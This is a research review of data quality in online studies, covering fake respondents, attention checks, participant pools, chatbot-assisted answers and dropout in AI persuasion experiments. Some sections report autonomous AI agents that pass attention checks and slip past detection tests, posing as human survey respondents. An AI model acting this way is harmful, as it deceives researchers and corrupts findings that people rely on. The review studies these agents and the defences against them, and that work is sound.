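The first method used trap questions about things that are almost certainly untrue of everyone. Respondents could claim to use Fizzypress, an invented social media platform, to have received payments from a railway agency that closed in 1920, or to have served on a rare class of icebreaker. They could also claim to have visited the International Space Station, and 10% did. Anyone who answered "yes" to at least one of these questions was counted as a bogus respondent.

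The second method, CloudResearch's Sentry, automatically tests people before a survey starts. It asks a few questions to catch inattention and the habit of answering "yes" to everything, checks whether a written answer fits the question, and examines technical data about the person's device and location. Of those who failed, 70% gave a problematic written answer.

The third method was to look respondents up in a commercial database of registered American voters. Only 49% agreed to give their name and address, 73% of those matched a record, and everyone else was counted as bogus.

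| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a problematic written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
| Average effect of answer order | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Registered voters who said they had voted (benchmark: about 77%) | 84% | 87% | 87% | 85% |
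| Harris's lead over Trump (actual result: about −2 points) | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

The first quality measure is whether a respondent said "yes" to ten or more of the questions, which few people can truthfully do because many of the questions were about uncommon characteristics. The second is whether a written answer made no sense, such as "Pizza" in reply to a question about what politicians should know. The order effect is how much more often respondents choose an option when it is listed first. For example, 43% of respondents said undocumented immigrants should not be allowed to stay legally when that option came first, but only 34% did when it came second. Attentive people should give much the same answers in either order.

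Trap questions and prescreening roughly halved the order effect. They also removed most of the people who said "yes" to everything, but this is a less demanding test because trap questions are designed to catch people who say "yes" too readily. Both methods left some bad answers in the data. Prescreening removed more than two and a half times as many people as the trap questions but produced data of similar quality, so it may have removed many honest respondents, though Mercer had no direct way to count them.

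Matching people to the voter file made the data worse on two of the three quality measures. Among people who refused to give their contact details, only 3% said "yes" to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. The method therefore removed many careful people who valued their privacy, as well as people who weren't registered to vote. Some bogus respondents still got through because they supplied details, possibly not their own, that matched a real voter.

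All three methods made the election estimates less accurate. Before screening, Harris and Trump were tied at 48%, close to the real result, in which Trump led by about two points. The estimate was close only because genuine respondents leaned too far towards Harris and bogus ones mostly said they had voted for Trump, so the two errors cancelled out. In an earlier Pew study, people who said "yes" to everything had favoured Biden when asked about the 2020 election, so Mercer suspects that many bogus respondents name the winner.

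Removing careless respondents also moved reported turnout further from its benchmark, but for a different reason. The option for having voted came last in the list, and careless people tend to choose options near the top, so removing them raised a figure that was already too high. A more accurate total is therefore weak evidence that a check works.

### Comparing participant pools

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by recruiting elsewhere. *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research* (Peer, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) compared several sources of participants in two studies with about 3,900 people in total. Three of the five researchers worked for Prolific, one of the platforms it compared, although the team preregistered its plans and published its data.

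The first study, run in September 2020, used no quality filters. On Prolific, 69% of participants passed both attention checks, compared with 46% on MTurk and about 22% on two commercial panels, Qualtrics and Dynata. Participants also had to summarise two sets of instructions in their own words. Graders who didn't know where each summary came from found that 81% of people on Prolific had understood both sets, compared with 42% on MTurk and about half on the two panels. To test honesty, the researchers paid a small bonus for every number puzzle that participants said they had solved, including one with no solution. On Prolific, 16% of people claimed to have solved that one, compared with 45% on MTurk.

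The second study, in March 2021, admitted only people with approval ratings of at least 95% and at least 100 previous submissions. Peer and colleagues also recruited some MTurk workers through CloudResearch, using its filter against low-quality workers. These workers passed attention checks more often than Prolific participants and understood the instructions about as well. MTurk workers who met only Amazon's requirements still did much worse. CloudResearch recruited from the same pool, so the difference came mainly from how it selected workers.

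These results are more than five years old, but Kay found a larger gap in 2024, using the 27 pairs of contradictory statements. Most pairs had the expected negative correlation on Connect (21 of 27) and Prolific (23 of 27), but 26 of the 27 had a positive correlation on MTurk. For "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk", the correlation was −0.56 on Connect, −0.48 on Prolific and +0.46 on MTurk, which means that MTurk participants who agreed more strongly with one statement also tended to agree more strongly with the other.

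Excluding careless workers didn't eliminate the positive correlations. Kay removed anyone who answered too fast, straight-lined, or failed at least two of four attention checks. This excluded 47% of the MTurk sample, yet 18 of the 27 pairs were still positively correlated. A second sample consisted of 600 MTurk workers with more than 500 completed tasks and approval ratings above 95%. Before exclusions, 26 pairs were again positively correlated. The same criteria removed 61% of this sample, more than in the unrestricted one, which suggests that researchers often approve careless work. After these exclusions, seven pairs were still positively correlated, and only the pair about being a Democrat or a Republican became clearly negative.

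The Connect and Prolific samples had only 100 people each, and Kay collected every sample within a few days, so the exact figures may not hold for other studies. Stricter checks might have worked better, but they would have raised the cost per usable answer. That cost can already make a cheap platform expensive. Kay cites a 2023 estimate that each high-quality respondent cost $4.36 on MTurk and $1.90 on Prolific, assuming the same base pay.

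### The dispute over MTurk

Webb and Tangney (2022) reported that only 14 of 529 respondents to their mental-health survey on MTurk, or 2.6%, were valid. They blamed bots for much of the bad data, and many readers took the figure as an estimate for MTurk as a whole. Cuskley and Sulik (2024) replied that the study's design was largely responsible for the bad data.

Much of the disagreement is about whom to count. Of the 529 respondents, 193 were ineligible, 136 failed a quiz about the consent form and 44 abandoned the task. Cuskley and Sulik argue that these people never really took part. Excluding them leaves 156 people, and the 14 valid respondents would be 9% of that group, which is still very low. But only 16 people, or about 10% of the 156, failed the attention checks. That is lower than the 14% to 18% of motivated or supervised participants who fail similar checks in person.

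Many of the other exclusions were harder to justify. The survey asked for at least 20 sentences of self-description and could take 50 minutes, for which participants probably received about $6. The researchers rejected 77 people for unusual answers, which could include sentences that several respondents shared, such as that they would get married or buy a car. Cuskley and Sulik note that these are ordinary expectations for people in their early twenties. Bored participants might also have written strange answers out of frustration. Cuskley and Sulik recommend surveys of 5 to 15 minutes and pay their own participants at least $12 an hour.

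Poor design can't explain everything, though. Kay's survey paid $8 an hour, took less than ten minutes and contained no essay questions, but the MTurk data were still unusable. In *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research*, Saravanos, Zervoudakis and colleagues (2021) offered more than $22 an hour to 564 of the platform's most highly rated workers, and 22% failed at least one of three checks. Cuskley and Sulik reject the 2.6% figure, but they accept an estimate that about 40% of unfiltered MTurk workers provide unacceptable data. They argue that researchers should expect this and do the filtering themselves, or pay a company to do it.

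The bad respondents also seem to be mostly human. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research from 2018 to 2023 by Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch. Litman's team showed pictures of objects such as eggplants to MTurk respondents who had a history of bad data and were supposed to be in the United States. In 96% of cases, they gave the Indian English name ("brinjal") instead of the American one ("eggplant"). The team also spoke to suspected bots by video and found people, many with limited English. Kay's data fit this explanation. When asked whether they were a large language model, 27% of workers in the unrestricted MTurk sample answered "English", apparently thinking the question was about what language they spoke.

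### When attentive people fail

Strict attention checks also flag participants who are trying. Cuskley and Sulik count participants as unusable only if they fail more than one check, because anyone can miss an occasional item. Suppose a study has 800 careful participants, who fail any given check 5% of the time, and 200 careless ones, who fail 60% of the time. Everyone answers four checks, and failures are independent.

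| Rule | Careful people removed | Careless people removed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone who fails at least one check | 148 of 800 | 195 of 200 |
| Remove anyone who fails at least two checks | 11 of 800 | 164 of 200 |

The stricter rule removes 31 more careless people but also 137 more careful ones. In practice, failures on different checks are often related. If an instruction is hard to see on a phone, a careful person may miss several checks, and allowing one mistake will not prevent their exclusion.

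The way a check is scored also affects how many people fail it. In Saravanos and colleagues' study of highly rated workers, most failures came from an honesty check, which asked whether people had paid enough attention for the researchers to use their answers. Only "strongly agree" counted as a pass, so people who merely agreed failed. Ninety-four workers failed this check, 31 failed a check with obvious statements about the world and 27 finished too fast, but only six failed all three. Either the checks measure different kinds of carelessness or some of them often fail people who were paying attention.

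Participants who are wrongly judged inattentive can lose pay and have their approval rating lowered. Xu and Malkin required workers to have approval ratings above 98%. A worker with 100 approved tasks would fall below that after three rejections, and so lose access to studies with the same requirement, even if all three rejections were mistakes.

Excluding people who fail attention checks can also make a sample less representative. Blatte and Schaffner cite earlier evidence that young, Black, male and less educated respondents are more likely to fail. Devices may explain some of these differences, since YouGov notes that younger, poorer and less educated respondents are more likely to take surveys on their phones. In a study of human oversight, these exclusions could leave judges who are unusually comfortable with long texts on a screen.

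The demographic data may be false, however. In Mercer's survey, trap questions flagged people who said they were Hispanic 22 percentage points more often than non-Hispanic white respondents. Bogus respondents often pretend to be Hispanic or young, perhaps to qualify for surveys that need people from those groups. A researcher who keeps flagged respondents to protect diversity may be keeping people who lied about their background.

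Checks can also become less useful as participants gain experience. In the first study by Peer and colleagues, MTurk workers did as well as Prolific participants on the more obvious of the two attention checks, but were only about half as likely to understand both sets of instructions. The researchers suggest that more experienced workers may be better at spotting checks. Unfamiliar questions may help, but only until participants learn to recognise them.

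### Attention checks and hard judging tasks

A judge can pass every attention check and still put little effort into judging the debate. Cuskley and Sulik warn that questions with hidden instructions measure attention only at one point in the task. Answering one takes a few seconds, but reading a 3,600-word debate takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary speed, and the judge then has to weigh the arguments. A participant may also use a chatbot to answer the check.

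Passing attention checks also doesn't show that people will act in good faith. In their second study, Peer and colleagues gave participants three opportunities to cheat. Two were puzzles with no solution, and the third was an invitation to a better-paid study for which they were too young. Only 35% of those who had passed both attention checks made no false claims, compared with 14% of those who had failed at least one. The checks identified a more honest group, but most people in it still made at least one false claim. Some of them may have sincerely thought they had solved a puzzle.

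Analysing patterns in people's answers is unlikely to help much in detecting careless judges. Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis trained software to learn which survey answers usually go together and flag people whose combinations were hard to predict. It worked best on surveys with many overlapping questions, where a careless answer to one conflicts with the answers to others. A judge who gives verdicts on a few unrelated debates doesn't provide overlapping answers to compare.

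The validation experiments also used much easier material. Kane and colleagues' mock vignettes averaged about 140 words, and the experiments that followed the vignettes measured opinions, which have no correct answer. A check that predicts who will react to a paragraph about student loans may not predict who will follow a long argument about chemistry. Researchers could test this by including a few debates with an error that any careful reader should find, then comparing how often judges who passed the check and judges who failed it miss the error. If the rates were the same, excluding the judges who failed would only make the sample smaller.

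## Observing how often participants use AI to answer

Attention checks don't reveal whether participants wrote their own answers, so researchers have measured AI-assisted responses by asking participants, recording what they type and reading their chat histories. The results range from 1% of submissions to 84% of participants, mainly because researchers counted different things, on different platforms, in tasks that gave people more or less reason to use AI.

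### Asking participants

*AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero. The researchers promised participants that admitting to AI use would not affect their eligibility for later studies. Nearly a third said they had used tools such as ChatGPT to help with open-ended questions, but less than 10% said they did so very often. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts. The question covered everything participants had ever done on the platform, so the result doesn't mean that AI wrote a third of the answers in a typical study.

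Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, surveyed 2,500 Prolific users in July 2026. They directly asked roughly a fifth of these users whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11.3% said yes. The rest took part in a list experiment, which lets people admit to something without revealing it individually. Participants see a list of statements and report only how many are true of them. Some lists include the sensitive statement and others don't. The difference in average count between the two groups estimates the share of people for whom that statement is true. This estimate was 14.2%, not significantly different from the direct answer, so the survey gave no clear evidence that embarrassment kept people from admitting AI use.

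The share of participants who said they had ever used AI on a study fell from a third in 2024 to 11% in 2026. A person's true answer to that question can't change from yes to no, so the drop must come from different participants, different wording, or less candid or less accurate answers. Self-reports can also miss AI use. None of the 150 Prolific participants in Xu and Malkin's experiments admitted using AI, although typing records suggested that a few had.

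### Recording copying, pasting and typing

The most alarming figure for Prolific, 45%, comes from a pilot study at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that recorded copying and pasting on a page with one open-ended question. One participant's answer included "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". A preprint, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), described up to 45% of submissions as evidently AI-mediated. The published version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026), is more careful and gives 45% as the share of participants who tried to copy text, paste text or both. Some of them may have been looking up a word or moving their own sentences around, so the figure does not show how many used a chatbot.

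Xu and Malkin combined self-reports with their stricter rules for copying and pasting. In July and August 2025, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk in the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy. The Prolific figure represents only four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 19%. The MTurk figure may not describe typical workers, because about 41% of the participants there had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some of them were working together.

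*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a larger study on Prolific. The researchers examined typing records from 928 people in three studies between May and July 2025. They flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of the answer, then checked by hand whether the person could have typed the answer. About 9% of participants submitted answers consistent with AI use or some other outside help, despite measures to deter it.

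These two studies agree closely, but both rely on typing records, which give little evidence of AI use when someone reads a chatbot's advice and then clicks on an answer. The records also can't show whether the same people use AI in every study or only occasionally.

### Reading donated ChatGPT histories

Sehgal and colleagues compared people's ChatGPT histories with their records of work on Prolific. They began with 767 people who used ChatGPT at least once a week and had already donated their histories to an unrelated study. Months later, 425 of them supplied their Prolific records, and 408 had usable submissions. The records covered 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026.

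For each submission, the researchers looked for ChatGPT messages that the participant had sent between starting and finishing the study. They found at least one in 1.76% of submissions. Many of those conversations had nothing to do with the study, so the researchers used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to classify whether ChatGPT had answered a question or contributed materially to the answer. ChatGPT had done so in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00%. The researchers detected no increase in this rate over the three years.

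People usually asked for help with only part of a study. In 40% of the assisted submissions, they sent ChatGPT only one message. In the rest, the time between the first and last messages was typically 29% of the time spent on the study. About 55% of assisted submissions involved help with a personal or subjective answer, such as an attitude or an evaluation, and 52% involved help with factual knowledge, reading comprehension or reasoning. Some involved both. In more than half, ChatGPT helped with a choice, a rating or another answer from a limited set. Prolific's optional detector for AI assistance covers only open-ended questions, so it would not check these answers.

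Researchers almost never withheld payment from participants for using AI. They approved payment for 99.6% of assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. In 60 cases, the chat history showed that the study had explicitly banned AI, and researchers still paid all 60 participants. They may not have noticed the AI use, or may have been unable to prove it. Some may have paid the participant but left the answer out of their analysis.

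### Why the figures differ

| Source | What the researchers counted | Platform | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulkey, on Zhang, Xu and Alvero | People who said they had ever used AI on open-ended questions | Prolific | Nearly a third |
| Sehgal and colleagues | People who said they had ever used AI on a study | Prolific | 11% directly, 14% with lists |
| Rilla and colleagues | People who tried to copy or paste on one page | Prolific | 45% |
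| Xu and Malkin | People flagged for AI use in one survey | Prolific and MTurk | 8% and 84% |
| Asher and colleagues | People whose typing did not account for their answers | Prolific | About 9% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Weekly ChatGPT users who had ever used it on a study | Prolific | 68% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions by those same users that involved ChatGPT's help | Prolific | 1% |

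The last two rows describe the same people. They had completed an average of about 1,750 submissions each, so even if everyone had only a 1 in 1,500 chance of using ChatGPT on any particular submission, about 69% would have used it at least once.

A few people used AI far more than others. The 21 heaviest users, about 5% of the sample, accounted for 64% of assisted submissions. They averaged more than 200 each, compared with fewer than seven for everyone else. Without them, the rate of AI assistance would have been 0.4%. Prolific could therefore prevent most AI assistance by removing a few people, if it could identify them in advance.

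The figure of 68% is probably less reliable than the figure of 1%. The lead researcher checked the model's judgements on 100 submissions and disagreed with 12. A single false alarm is enough for a worker with dozens of ChatGPT conversations during studies to be counted as having used AI, whereas false alarms and missed cases can partly cancel out in the overall rate. The survey answers also suggest a lower number. About 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT every week, so if 68% of those had used it on a study, at least 43% of all respondents should have said so. Some may have forgotten a single use among hundreds of studies, though, and the people who donated their histories may have done more studies than most.

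The 1% rate could be too high or too low for Prolific as a whole. The sample excluded people who rarely use ChatGPT, which would push the rate up. But 76.5% of the donors also used another chatbot more than once a month, and the researchers did not have those histories. People who often break the rules might also be less willing to donate their records. Sehgal and colleagues reduced this risk by collecting the chat histories first, for another purpose. Participants who later declined to share their Prolific records had used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed.

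### Long writing and judging tasks

The rate of AI use for writing an essay or judging a debate could differ from the 1% rate across all kinds of studies. Suppose that long writing tasks make up 3% of submissions and that people use AI for a quarter of them. The overall rate would still be 1% if people used AI for about 0.26% of the other submissions. Sehgal and colleagues can't rule out this kind of pattern, because they classified the content only of submissions that overlapped with ChatGPT use and don't know how many of the others involved long writing.

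People were more likely to use ChatGPT on submissions that took longer or paid more. Demanding studies may lead people to seek help, but consulting a chatbot also takes time, and a message is more likely to fall within a longer session. The study also excluded submissions longer than two hours, which could include long debates or red-teaming sessions.

Summarising resembles judging more closely, because both require people to read a long text and produce a short answer. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), participants read a medical text of about 400 words and summarised it in at least 100. According to Xu and Malkin, the same team estimated that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers used AI for summarising. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use in text-heavy online work at close to a third.

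A debate of several thousand words is even more tiring to read, and a judge can get a verdict on it from a chatbot in seconds. Researchers planning a debate study therefore shouldn't assume that only 1% of judges will use AI. The 8% to 9% found in short written surveys on Prolific is a more cautious estimate, although it could still be too low for a long transcript.

### Autonomous agents

Autonomous agents could answer in participants' place, leaving a study with no human answers. Sean Westwood, who also led the research on political violence, built one such agent, which he called a synthetic respondent. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) reports that it passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. The paper won the Cozzarelli Prize from *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), according to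 Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026).

Less powerful models can pass simple checks too. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) ran agents through a test survey 600 times, using three small models that anyone can download. Some runs failed before the end, but the agents passed the text and image attention checks in every run they completed.

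Critics replied that an agent's ability to finish a survey does not show that agents are common in real studies. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that an agent on Prolific would also need an account with a believable history and would have to avoid detection across many studies. They also object that Westwood withheld the code, so others cannot check the results. PNAS rejected their reply. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the outcome, but they are right to distinguish what agents can do from how often people use them. Prolific's chief executive made a similar case in an open letter, *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026).

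Prolific also funded a study of how common agents are, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. Prolific's own detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Andrew Gordon, the lead researcher and a Prolific employee, thinks the flagged responses probably came from older automated scripts, because they were of poor quality, while real chatbots did better than humans on most measures. The tool had correctly classified 125 surveys by chatbots and 124 by people, but with so few people tested, it could still wrongly flag up to about 2.4% of humans, enough to explain every flagged response outside MTurk. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate, objected that outside researchers can't test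 the tool.

An independent comparison found higher rates. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several commercial agents. They kept five tests that most humans passed and many agents failed. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, compared with 6.0% of participants on Prolific, 10.8% on Connect, 19.6% on Qualtrics and 41.0% on MTurk. Prolific's rate was not significantly different from the in-person rate.

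Someone at home might fail a test without using an agent, by looking up an answer or pasting in text, which people in the supervised group were less likely to do. The tests might also miss better agents. One specialist who knew all the tests built an agent that was never caught, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Someone trying to earn money would lose money with such an agent, but the cost might not deter someone who wanted to manipulate a poll.

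Zhang and colleagues also showed how flagged responses can change a result. They asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. MTurk participants rated it 2.33 on average, compared with 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed the flagged responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the remaining difference was not significant. But people who use AI may sincerely think it is acceptable, so the exclusions may have removed some real opinions. MTurk will matter less in future because it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

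### What AI assistance does to each kind of study

In a debate study, a judge who asks a chatbot for the answer replaces a human verdict with another model's. If a share a of judges do this,

observed accuracy = (1 − a) × human accuracy + a × chatbot accuracy.

Suppose judges are right 60% of the time on their own and a chatbot is right 90% of the time. If 20% of judges use the chatbot, the group will score 66%. The researchers might think that debate helps people supervise a more capable AI, when part of the improvement came from a different AI. Asher and colleagues found that people who appeared to have outside help outperformed others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. A researcher who keeps only the most accurate judges may therefore keep the ones who used AI.

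The error is worse if one condition encourages more AI use. Suppose neither debate nor consultancy has any effect on human judges, but 20% of debate judges and 5% of consultancy judges use the chatbot, perhaps because the debates are longer. Debate judges will score 66% and consultancy judges 61.5%, giving debate a false advantage of 4.5 points. Guessing has the opposite effect, because it lowers accuracy in the more tiring condition. A bonus for correct answers could backfire by rewarding judges who ask a chatbot.

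Studies of over-reliance can go wrong in a similar way. A participant might check the study's AI against ChatGPT and correctly reject a wrong answer. The researchers would record this as appropriate scepticism, even though people without a second chatbot might have accepted the mistake.

Persuasion studies often compare an AI persuader with human ones. If some of the humans send AI-written messages, the study partly compares AI with AI. Suppose an AI shifts attitudes by 10 points and human persuaders shift them by 6. If a quarter of the human persuaders let the AI write everything, their average effect will rise to 7 points, and the study will measure the AI's advantage as 3 points instead of 4. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting in their experiment, which made it harder to send AI-written messages, but people could still retype them.

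The person being persuaded can also use a chatbot, so that the AI persuader is arguing with another AI. Researchers who rely on engagement metrics may mistake this for effort. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users answered an open question with a median of 31 words, compared with 12 for everyone else. Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that AI answers used more neutral and abstract language than answers people had written before ChatGPT was released, so AI-written replies could hide strong feelings that persuasion researchers want to observe.

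Even people who don't use AI may behave differently because they think others do, an effect Rilla and colleagues call "LLM spillover". A persuadee who suspects that a human opponent is pasting from ChatGPT might trust that person less, which would reduce the measured effect of human persuasion.

In red-teaming, an AI-written attack that exposes a fault is still useful if the researchers only want to find faults. But if they want to know which faults ordinary people would find, or how well human testers perform, the result partly measures the chatbot that wrote the attacks.

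AI assistance can dilute an effect, as inattention does. Asher and colleagues estimated through simulations that the level of assistance they found could reduce effects by 10% and increase the required sample size by up to 30%. But a chatbot's answers have a pattern, unlike random answers, so they can also push results in a particular direction. Sehgal and colleagues cite a projection by Westwood and Samuel Frederick in which 4.4% assistance inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points.

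### Bans, disabled pasting and task design

The simplest way to deter participants from using AI is to ask them not to. Xu and Malkin added a page to their Prolific survey that explained why they needed real people's opinions and asked participants to agree not to use AI. The number of suspected users fell from four of 50 to none of 50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the summarising study, participants read that they must not use ChatGPT and that the researchers would be monitoring them. According to Rilla and colleagues, up to 24% of participants still used AI after being asked not to.

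A request not to use AI may work better on some agents than on people. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three commercial agents on their survey. Anthropic's Claude completed 17 of 30 runs of the ordinary version but refused all 30 when the survey asked for answers without AI. Perplexity's agent went from 21 completed runs to seven, while Google's Gemini refused every version. Newer agents may behave differently, but the request takes almost no effort to include.

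Xu and Malkin tested disabling pasting only on MTurk, with mixed results. They estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI, compared with 83.7% in the ordinary survey. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because disabling pasting also disabled their main way of detecting AI use. The share who admitted using AI, which they could measure in both groups, fell only from 39% to 31%. Disabling pasting also didn't ensure that participants made an effort, since 29.4% gave low-quality answers. Xu and Malkin recommend allowing and recording pastes instead, though they suspect that a restriction would work better on other platforms.

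After their pilot study, Rilla and colleagues blocked pasting, added tests for automated software and hid an instruction in text invisible to people. In the main study, 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste, and 1.6% gave the word specified in the hidden instruction. These rates are much lower than the 45% in the pilot, but the team introduced all the measures at once without a control group, so nobody can tell which of them helped. Several people who passed every test still gave identical nonsensical answers.

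Changing the task might reduce the temptation to use AI. Many people in Zhang, Xu and Alvero's survey said they used it when instructions were unclear, so clearer instructions may help. Shortening a survey that is already short may not help much. Xu and Malkin suspected AI use in 2% of participants in a ten-minute survey and 8% in a five-minute one, although the groups were too small to show a real difference. Researchers can also present material as images or video, but some chatbots can read images. Spoken answers and live video sessions are stronger evidence that a person is responding, but both raise privacy concerns, and live sessions take much more staff time.

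Completion time is a poor way to identify AI users afterwards. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44 of 100 researchers with experience of collecting written answers online said they had noticed AI-written ones, and 28 of those 44 had treated unusually fast completion as a sign. But suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's survey took a median of about ten minutes, compared with about six for everyone else. Although that difference was not statistically significant, it does not support the idea that AI users finish faster.

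More than half of the 44 researchers removed the suspected answers, while six kept them without any label. In an experiment, removing them can cause post-treatment bias if one condition led more people to use AI. Recording how people type in a writing screener avoids this problem, but it can only catch people who use AI for the sentence or two that the screener asks for. A judge may write those sentences themselves and use a chatbot only when given a 3,600-word debate.

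## Screening, dropout and effort in persuasion experiments

### From the writing screener to the second rating

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with a total of 76,977 British adults from Prolific. People had to pass a short writing task before taking part. They then answered questions about themselves and were randomly assigned one political issue. They rated their agreement with three statements about the issue from 0 to 100, then explained their view in a text box.

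The software assigned them to a condition only at this point. Some talked to an AI that argued for a set position, some read a 200-word AI-written message, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Conversations lasted between two and ten turns. Afterwards, participants rated the three statements again and explained any change.

The researchers estimated persuasion by comparing the second ratings of treated and control participants, adjusting for their first ratings. Careless answers mostly shrink the estimated effect. Differences in dropout between conditions and participants who say out of politeness that they changed their minds are greater threats to the results.

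Participants received a fixed fee and could leave after two turns, but they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that people found the conversations engaging, which is reasonable because each extra turn lowered a participant's hourly pay. However, the average doesn't show how many people left after two turns, and a participant could complete seven turns with minimal replies such as "ok".

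### Dropout after assignment

Attrition between assignment and the second rating was low in these experiments, ranging from 1.72% to 3.53%, with some evidence that it differed between conditions. The researchers repeated their analyses assuming that everyone who left had kept their original attitude, and the main results barely changed.

That assumption may be too favorable to the AI, since some people might have left because its arguments annoyed them. But with so few dropouts, even a less favorable assumption makes little difference. Across the conditions tested, the AI moved attitudes by an average of 9.4 points. If 3.53% of treated participants left and their attitudes did not change, the effect falls to 9.1 points. If they all moved 20 points away from the AI's position, it falls to 8.4.

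Attrition was slightly higher in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which compared AI with human persuaders. Its four experiments included 6,923 persuadees, many of whom took part in several sessions, giving 18,978 conversations. Of the persuadees who passed the GPT-4-scored engagement screener, 5.0%, 4.3%, 4.9% and 3.5% in the four experiments dropped out before the outcome was measured. In the first two experiments, attrition was lower in the AI and control conditions than among people talking to humans.

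One likely reason is the wait for replies, since elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write each one and the AI took less than a second. Impatient people may therefore have been more likely to leave a human partner, and those who remained could differ from the people who talked to the AI.

The researchers calculated Lee bounds, which allow for the worst and best cases of this imbalance, and AI's advantage over humans stayed positive throughout. To see roughly why, suppose the human conditions lost 6% of persuadees, the AI condition lost 3%, and final ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points. Removing the top 3.1% of ratings from the AI condition would lower its average by about 1.8 points, well below AI's 4.6-point lead over elite debaters.

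These attrition rates cover only persuadees who had been matched with a partner. People assigned to a human persuader were less likely to get a conversation, because a human had to be available. The researchers report that this did not change who was in the analysis, and that neither the missed matches nor the longer waits changed AI's advantage.

Dropout was more uneven in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a pair of experiments on whether AI can weaken belief in conspiracy theories. In the second experiment, participants discussed their belief with an AI, read a single AI message addressing it, or chatted with an AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. The dropout rate was 5.08% for the conversation about the belief, 0.82% for the single message and 2.40% for the unrelated chat. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

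Costello and colleagues also assumed that the beliefs of people who left had not changed, and the conversation still reduced belief by 12.5 points more than the unrelated chat. The reported figures allow a more severe test, which assumes that participants who left had started at about 80 on the 100-point belief scale, close to the average. Even if all 18 who left the conversation had become completely certain of their conspiracy theory, and all five who left the unrelated chat had abandoned theirs, the conversation would still have reduced belief by about 9.5 points more. Unequal dropout therefore can't explain the result.

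### Studies that lost many more participants

Other persuasion studies have kept far fewer of the people they recruited. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) had participants talk aloud with an AI about whether feminism had gone too far. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested whether warning people that AI can manipulate them makes it less persuasive. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) had Italian adults talk to the same model about the same topic once a week for four weeks.

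| Study | Recruited | Analysed | Share kept | Largest source of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand, first experiment | 2,361 | 1,992 | 84% | 312 failed attention and bot checks |
| Orchinik and Rand, second experiment | 1,555 | 1,216 | 78% | 144 failed checks and 135 left after assignment |
| Frantzi and colleagues | 1,082 | 616 | 57% | 254 passed the first check but were lost later |
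| Costello and colleagues, second experiment | 2,082 | 903 | 43% | 483 used a mobile device |
| Costello and colleagues, first experiment | 3,988 | 1,290 | 32% | 1,828 described no conspiracy belief |
| Carrillo and colleagues | 2,644 | 770 | 29% | 1,830 did not finish four weekly sessions |

The share of recruits a study keeps is a poor guide to participants' effort. Costello and colleagues kept only 32% of recruits in their first experiment, but most of the others had no conspiracy belief to discuss. Orchinik and Rand kept 84%, although 13% of their recruits failed a check. Most of these losses came before assignment to conditions, so they don't make the groups less comparable.

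The voice study has a more serious problem, because 254 (29.2%) of the 870 people who passed the first attention check are missing from the analysis. Frantzi and colleagues think most had technical difficulties, since 107 never opened the voice application and 92 opened it but had no conversation. That may be true, but someone who decided against discussing feminism aloud would leave the same record. The researchers also asked ten people to withdraw for insufficient engagement. Four had said only a sentence or two, four had audio trouble and two had incoherent conversations.

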